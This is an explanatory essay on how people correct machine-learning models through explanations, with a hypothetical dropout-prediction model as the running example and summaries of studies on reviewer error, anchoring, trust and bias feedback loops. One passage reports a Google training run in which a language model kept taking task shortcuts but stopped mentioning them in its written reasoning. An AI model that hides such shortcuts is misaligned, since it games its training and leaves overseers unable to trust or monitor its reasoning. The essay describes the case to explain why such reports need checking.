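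Equal approval rates may not have been what the participants wanted. In the first study, car ownership was the feature that most people adjusted. The 39 people who changed it cut its weight by 63% on average, while the 22 who adjusted income roughly quadrupled its weight. These participants may have been judging whether applicants could afford the loan. Combining everyone's feedback also mixed conflicting views. In the second study, one measure of equal treatment by age improved on average when each person had their own model, but got worse in the shared model.

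None of these experiments put a corrected model to use and then retrained it on what people did next, so it is unknown whether corrections would weaken a real feedback loop or whether the shortcut would return with the next year's data. A district that wants a correction to last could save the reason for it as well as the mark. A rule such as "ignore visits that followed a high score" would let the district mark new pupils' data automatically each time it retrains the model.

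### What a correction cannot repair

Even a perfect correction, based on a faithful explanation, only changes how a model uses its existing data and can't supply records that nobody collected. A loan officer can stop a model from relying on irregular income, but the bank still won't know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Taka and colleagues' first study had the same problem. The 1,000 applications participants saw had no recorded outcomes, so reversing a rejection added an opinion to the training data rather than evidence that the applicant would repay.

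A correction also cannot undo an outcome that the model has changed. In the bank example at the start, an officer could mark the previous interest rate as a bad reason, but the extra defaults would stay in the data, and the retrained model would attribute them to income or job history instead.

Removing a bad reason from a model can leave its wrong answer in place. Ross and colleagues cite a hospital model trained on pneumonia patients, which learned that those with asthma were at lower risk of readmission. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but these patients had received better care. If a doctor marked asthma as irrelevant, the model would treat patients with asthma like similar patients without it, and still underestimate their risk. To fix this, the doctor would have to specify that asthma should raise the predicted risk, which the penalty does not allow. Ross and colleagues suggest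 adding that option in future work.

Marking a feature as irrelevant can even remove information the district needs. Suppose 100 pupils each have a 40% chance of dropping out without help, and the district arranges counselling for 60 of them, chosen at random, which halves their risk. Twelve of the 60 then drop out, along with 16 of the other 40. A model that uses the counselling visits can learn that the risk is 20% with counselling and 40% without. If a reviewer marks the visits as irrelevant, the model will predict 28% for everyone, which is too low for any pupil who gets no help.

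Before correcting the model, the district should separate visits made before a pupil was scored from those made afterwards. The earlier visits may be a shortcut that carries over an old prediction. The later visits are a record of treatment and should stay in the model.

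## Whether people's corrections can be relied on

The school district's repair depends on a counsellor who can tell which visits followed a high score. In many experiments on correction, researchers assumed such a reviewer by generating the corrections from answers they already had. Real reviewers make mistakes, and checking a long series of a model's answers may change what they notice and believe. When developers retrain on the corrections, the next model picks up the reviewers' mistakes as well as their knowledge.

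### Missed errors and false corrections

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) measured how well people check a machine's suggestions. They showed 2,784 people ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI system had supposedly extracted, and asked whether the figure was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures by hand so that they could plant errors. Seven of the tables counted towards the results, and four of those had a wrong figure. On average, people judged about two thirds of the seven correctly.

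They caught 82% of the figures with mistaken digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or emissions category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for counting emissions to spot. A shortcut in a dropout model is closer to these errors, since a visit count looks sensible to anyone who doesn't know how the district assigns visits.

Reviewers also change answers that were right, and when the model is accurate, they can introduce more errors than they fix. Suppose reviewers correct 70% of wrong yes-or-no labels and wrongly change 10% of right ones. If 50 of 1,000 labels are wrong, the reviewers fix 35 but introduce 95 new errors, leaving 110 wrong labels. At these rates, review improves the data only if more than one label in eight was wrong to begin with.

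An institution can measure both rates by mixing in cases whose answers it knows. It can also require two reviewers to agree before it changes a label. If they judged independently, they would fix about 25 labels in this example and introduce errors in about 10 others, leaving 35 wrong. But people who have seen the same suggestion may make the same mistake, so Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between reviewers can make their work look better than it is.

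Half of the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer figures than the other participants did, so they missed more errors but also raised fewer false alarms. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, but the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics. If missed errors are the main worry, an institution could let reviewers flag a case with one click and ask someone else to work out the correction.

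People who had expressed favourable views of AI in an earlier survey missed more errors than sceptics. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about these people may explain the difference. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect.

### The order of cases

A reviewer who sees a model succeed ten times in a row may stop looking for errors. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, found some evidence of this among 110 students. The students had to check whether kitchen staff were following rules, using a system that recognised actions and objects in cooking videos. Some students began with rules that the system handled well, and others with rules that exposed its weaknesses.

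People who saw the system's strengths first made more mistakes than those who saw its weaknesses first, apparently because they relied on it too much. Those who saw its weaknesses first underestimated how well it recognised the things it was good at. Explaining the system's answers did not reduce the number of mistakes in either group.

But the students could not correct the system, and they chose which videos to inspect. For *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025), Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues therefore ran two experiments closer to explanatory interactive learning, with 713 people in total. Participants saw blurred photographs, each containing a face and a box that supposedly marked the region a model had used to detect the face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it onto the face.

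In the first experiment, 359 people each checked boxes marking faces in the same 40 photographs, and 60% of the boxes were correct. The share of correct boxes rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed at 60% for the third. The quality of the corrections was almost identical across the groups, with participants' boxes covering an average of 76% of the face's true area in the first two groups and 75% in the third.

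Only one result clearly looked like an effect of the order in which people saw the model's errors. When a photograph was hard to read and the model's box was wrong, people who had seen most of the errors early ended with a box that overlapped the model's by 19%, compared with 24% in the other two groups. The difficulty of the photograph mattered far more than the order, as participants' boxes covered 88% of the face in easy photographs and 62% in hard ones.

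The second experiment tested whether impressions carry over from one session to the next. The 354 participants first met a model that was right 40%, 60% or 80% of the time. The researchers then told them that the model had been updated, and everyone checked the same second set of photographs. Participants in all three groups covered 78% of the face on average. Their earlier experience did not affect how much they agreed with the model or trusted it, although it slightly affected how well they handled wrong boxes compared with right ones.

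Beck and colleagues' results also support this. In their experiment, the first three suggestions were either all correct or all incorrect, and this made no difference to how well people judged the next seven. Order therefore seems to be a minor problem when reviewers can check each answer against something in front of them. It is less clear whether this holds for a counsellor reviewing dropout predictions, who can't tell from a record whether the pupil will leave.

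An institution can guard against the effect with little effort by shuffling the cases separately for each reviewer. It can then test for the effect by comparing the corrections of reviewers who happened to see many errors early with those of reviewers who saw them late. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that participants may have reset their expectations after the supposed update, which is a reason to tell reviewers when a model has changed.

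### How correcting a system affects trust in it

Giving people a way to correct a system can reduce their trust in it. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) found this in an experiment with 153 people, reported in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*. Participants reviewed 90 photographs in which a system had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. One group corrected the boxes and believed that the system was learning from their corrections. The other only reported whether each result was right.

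The people who corrected the boxes trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, whether its accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over three rounds, fell from 90% to 70%, or stayed at 80%. The researchers suggest that errors are easier to remember than successes because fixing them takes time and effort.

*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), a later paper by the same team, reports three experiments that separate some of the possible causes. The first had 107 participants, some of them from the earlier study, and kept the system's accuracy at 80% throughout. Believing that the system was learning made no difference. People who redrew boxes took a more negative view of how the system had changed than people who only marked results right or wrong. But the difference in their estimates of its accuracy was borderline, and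 the difference in trust was not statistically significant. According to the abstract, correcting lowered both, but the 2020 experiment supports that claim better than this one does.

In the other two experiments, 144 online workers and 94 students reviewed a program that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. The program displayed the five words that had most influenced each answer. One group gave no feedback that would supposedly change the program. A second group corrected the program's answers and rated the words, and a third also edited the list. Trust and perceived accuracy did not differ between the groups.

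Honeycutt and colleagues think the type of correction explains the contrast. A face is either in the box or not, so correcting a box means fixing an obvious mistake. People can reasonably disagree about which five words best indicate a topic, so editing the list may feel more like teaching the program their own way of thinking. However, no single experiment varied how subjective the corrections were. The text program also gave reasons for its answers, while a box around a face explains very little, which could account for some of the difference.

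Participants in every group of the text experiments thought the program became more accurate each round, although it never learned and was right 80% of the time throughout. This may be the greater danger for explanatory interactive learning, in which people mark words or features. Counsellors who have spent weeks correcting a dropout model could sincerely report that it is improving when it has not changed.

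The district can ask its counsellors to estimate the model's accuracy and compare their estimates with the measured figure. Showing them the measured figure after each update may help to keep their trust in line with the model's accuracy, but the district should use the measurement to decide whether to keep or replace the model. Too little trust can also be harmful. Honeycutt and colleagues cite a case in which train operators who distrusted automatic alarms switched them off, and accidents increased.

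In these experiments, participants had to give feedback on every case. People who can choose when to correct a system might react differently. Honeycutt and colleagues cite work by Dietvorst and co-authors in which people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust it even slightly.

### When the model picks the cases

Reviewers' impressions also depend on which cases they see. The usual procedure is to send them cases where the model is uncertain, because their answers should improve it most. But a model can be wrong with high confidence about a whole group of cases, and this procedure would then send reviewers none of them.

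Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020), in *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning*, call the result narrative bias. They illustrate it with 941 blue points and 100 red ones on a flat surface. The red points form 25 small clusters in a regular grid, and the blue points are scattered everywhere else. A model that starts with five labelled points has found only a few red clusters and classifies the rest of the surface as blue with high confidence. It is uncertain only near the edges of the clusters it has found, so the computer keeps selecting points there for the reviewer to check. The model soon classifies those points correctly, so the reviewer sees repeated successes while most of the red clusters remain undiscovered.

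A model that predicts which pupils will drop out could fail in the same way. Suppose it has learned that pupils with good grades graduate, and so misses those who leave to care for a sick parent. If it gives these pupils a 2% risk of dropping out, a counsellor who reviews only uncertain cases, with risks near 50%, will never review theirs.

Popordanoska and colleagues propose letting the person choose the cases with the help of a global explanation, which summarises the whole model instead of a single prediction. Their version works as follows:

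1. The computer divides the data into groups of similar cases.
2. For each group, it displays a typical case, a short description and the label the model usually gives.
3. The person looks for a group where that label seems wrong and supplies a counterexample from it.
4. The computer retrains the model, updates the summary and asks again.

In the district, one line of the summary might read "Students with good grades and few absences will graduate". A counsellor who remembers such students who didn't graduate could look up their records and add them.

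On the red and blue points, the model learned faster with this method than with asking about uncertain points, choosing points at random, or having a person supply examples of each colour without a summary. By the time the simulated person had no errors left to correct, the model performed as well as one trained on all the data.

The researchers also simulated less attentive people, using a number θ for how reliably a person picks the groups with the most errors. The chance of picking a group with m errors is proportional to e^(θm), so with θ = 0.1, a person is about seven times as likely to pick a group with 20 errors as a group with none. The method still brought a significant improvement with this value of θ.

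This test favoured the method, because the simulated person always found an error in the group they picked if there was one. A real counsellor might misread the summary or "correct" a case that was already right. The summary may also be too coarse to reveal a small group, and studying it takes more effort than judging one case. Popordanoska and colleagues suggest that the computer and the person take turns picking cases.

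A random sample is a useful check on both the cases the computer selects and those the reviewers choose, because neither of those can give a fair estimate of the overall error rate and a random sample can. But it is a poor way to find rare failures. If a group makes up 1% of pupils, a random sample of 200 has a 13% chance of including none of them, so the district also needs the reviewers' own searches.

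### How reviewers pick up a model's bias

Even if the cases are well chosen, working with a model may change the reviewers' judgement. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) traced a small bias from people to a model and then to other people.

Fifty people each saw 100 sets of 12 faces, for half a second per set, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained a neural network on these answers. On new sets, half of them more sad, the network answered "sad" 65% of the time.

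The network exaggerated the bias because the answers were unreliable. When the researchers trained it on accurate labels with 3% switched towards "sad", its bias was also 3 percentage points. When they used random labels, 53% of them "sad", the network answered "sad" every time. Nothing in a picture helps to predict a random label, so the best strategy is to always give the more common answer, which is right 53% of the time. The participants' own answers, which were right 63% of the time, produced a bias between these two.

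Corrections that are both noisy and slightly one-sided can therefore distort a model more than their average bias suggests. Forcing the network to choose between two answers causes part of this distortion. A well-calibrated system trained on the random labels would give each picture a 53% probability of being sad. Keeping that probability, instead of converting it to a single answer, should limit the exaggeration.

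On each of 300 trials, new participants gave their own answer, then saw the network's and could change theirs. A second group saw answers from people instead. A third saw the network's answers but believed they came from people, and a fourth saw people's answers but believed they came from the network. The table gives the results for the four groups of 50.

| Answers shown | Source that participants believed in | Changed their answer after a disagreement | First answers of "sad", first block | First answers of "sad", last block |
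|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network's | AI | 33% | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| The network's | A person | 17% | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| People's | AI | 32% | 49.0% | 54.6% |
| People's | A person | 11% | No significant change | Average over all blocks: 51.5% |

The last two columns count only the answers that participants gave before seeing anyone else's for that set of faces. Participants who knowingly worked with the network had shown no bias in earlier trials on their own, but by the end they leaned towards "sad" by more than 11 points. They had no answer to copy at that point, so they had learned to see the faces differently. Believing that an answer came from an AI system made people much more willing to switch, and both this belief and the network's stronger bias contributed to what they learned.

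The effect depends on the system's quality. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right, working in turn with an accurate system, a noisy one, and one whose estimates were about 25 points too high. The biased system raised people's own estimates by about two points. The accurate one reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. When other participants worked with only one of these systems for longer, both effects grew. People also failed to notice much of the harm, as they thought the accurate system had influenced them more than the biased one when both had influenced them about equally.

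Glickman and Sharot also tested Stable Diffusion, a commercial image generator. They showed participants its pictures of financial managers, 85% of which were of white men. Afterwards, participants more often picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager. Seeing abstract patterns instead had no such effect.

These results suggest how correction can itself become a feedback loop. Suppose counsellors review a dropout model that overestimates the risk for pupils from one neighbourhood. After a few hundred cases, they may come to see those pupils as riskier and leave the high scores uncorrected. The district then retrains the model on their reviews, which seem to confirm its estimates, and the next group of counsellors learns from a more biased model. Glickman and Sharot did not retrain the network on the later participants' answers, so they did not show how much such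 a loop would increase the bias.

### Collecting judgements first

A reviewer who answers before seeing the model's prediction cannot copy it. *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems* (2024), a review of research on how people use explanations, describes an experiment in which people relied too heavily on a model's stated confidence when they saw it on its own. They did not do so when they saw it after making their own prediction. For explanatory interactive learning, the district could arrange each review like this:

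1. The counsellor reads the pupil's record, estimates the risk and marks the facts that matter most.
2. The system saves these answers, then displays the model's prediction and explanation.
3. The counsellor corrects the explanation and may revise the estimate.
4. The system saves the revised answers separately.

If the district saves both sets of answers, it can see how often people defer to the model. For former pupils, whose outcomes are known, it can also check whether they were right to defer.

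This procedure limits the feedback loop but doesn't eliminate it. Glickman and Sharot's participants also answered before seeing the model's response, and their initial answers still became more biased. Answering first keeps the model's prediction for a case from influencing the reviewer's initial judgement of it, but what the reviewer absorbed from earlier cases can still influence that judgement.

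To detect this slower change, the district can keep a few reviewers who never see the model's output and give them the same cases as the reviewers who do. It would need about 530 judgements from each group to have an even chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 56%, the average change among the people who knowingly worked with the network. This is a rough estimate from the sample-size formula for testing outcomes before deployment, and the real number would be higher because judgements from the same person tend to be alike. If the two groups' judgements start to differ, the district can train on those of the reviewers who haven't seen the model's output, or rotate people between reviewing with and without it.

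The form of the explanation may also matter. The same review describes a study by Chen and colleagues in which people who saw graphs of feature weights became anchored on the model's predictions, while those who saw similar past cases assessed the predictions more critically. A counsellor who has to mark features will need a list of them, but the system could show similar former pupils first.

### Corrections that change only the explanation

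Corrections from careful and independent reviewers can still fail to change how a model works. If an explanation doesn't match what the model uses to make its predictions, correcting it may improve only the explanation.

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a clear case, a training run in which developers accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the reasoning a language model writes before it answers. Shortcuts here are ways of getting through a task, not features in the data. Google reports that shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, while the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the training by the written reasoning would have greatly overestimated its success and lost part of the evidence needed to find the remaining shortcuts. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't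 penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

The penalty that Ross and colleagues designed depends instead on how much the prediction changes when a marked feature changes slightly. Rewording the model's stated reasons doesn't reduce it, so training has to alter the calculation that produces the prediction.

A flexible model can satisfy this penalty while still using the feature. Suppose a neural network's predictions are flat around every whole number of counsellor visits but jump halfway between five and six. Every pupil has a whole number of visits, so the slope is zero wherever training checks it, and the penalty is zero too. But a pupil with six visits gets a higher score than an otherwise identical pupil with five. Adding counterexamples, as Teso and Kersting do, would work better here, because the copies have visit counts on both sides of the jump.

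The district can test for this by replacing each pupil's visit count with that of another pupil chosen at random, and recording how far the prediction moves. In the earlier example, one standard deviation of extra visits raised the predicted risk from 20% to 53%. After a successful correction, the prediction should barely move. This test measures how the feature affects the prediction, whatever the explanation shows. It does not detect substitutes, such as a count of meetings with parents, so the district should also swap groups of related features together.

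Reading more explanations is not a good alternative. Nourani and colleagues asked their students to predict how the cooking system would respond to new images. Students who had seen its explanations were right 60% of the time, the same as those who had not, but were more confident in their predictions.

### Testing where the shortcut is absent

A model that passes the swapping test may still have lost useful information, or learned a substitute that nobody thought to swap. The most informative check is to test its predictions on cases where the shortcut doesn't work. Besides a holdout set, the district could use pupils from the years before scores were introduced, or from schools that assign counselling by some other rule.

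The uncorrected model has an unfair advantage on the usual data, as in the example of the diseased leaves and the gel beneath them. Suppose it is correct for 84% of pupils there, and the corrected model for 80%. Suppose also that, among 400 pupils whose visits did not follow a score, the two models disagree on 80, and the corrected model is right on 56 of those. Its accuracy on the 400 pupils is then 8 percentage points higher, with a margin of error of about four points. The district should prefer the corrected model despite its lower accuracy on the usual data.

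The comparison is less reliable the more these pupils differ from the rest. Schools that never used scores may be smaller or richer, and records from before the scores may be out of date. It also helps to train a third model with the same number of corrections applied to randomly chosen features. If that model improves as much as the one the counsellors corrected, the benefit came from something other than their knowledge, such as the model relying less on any single feature.

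Even after a successful test, the shortcut can return the next time the model is retrained, either directly or through a substitute. For each retraining, the district therefore needs a new group of pupils whose visits don't depend on scores, and it has to plan for that group before it calculates the year's scores.
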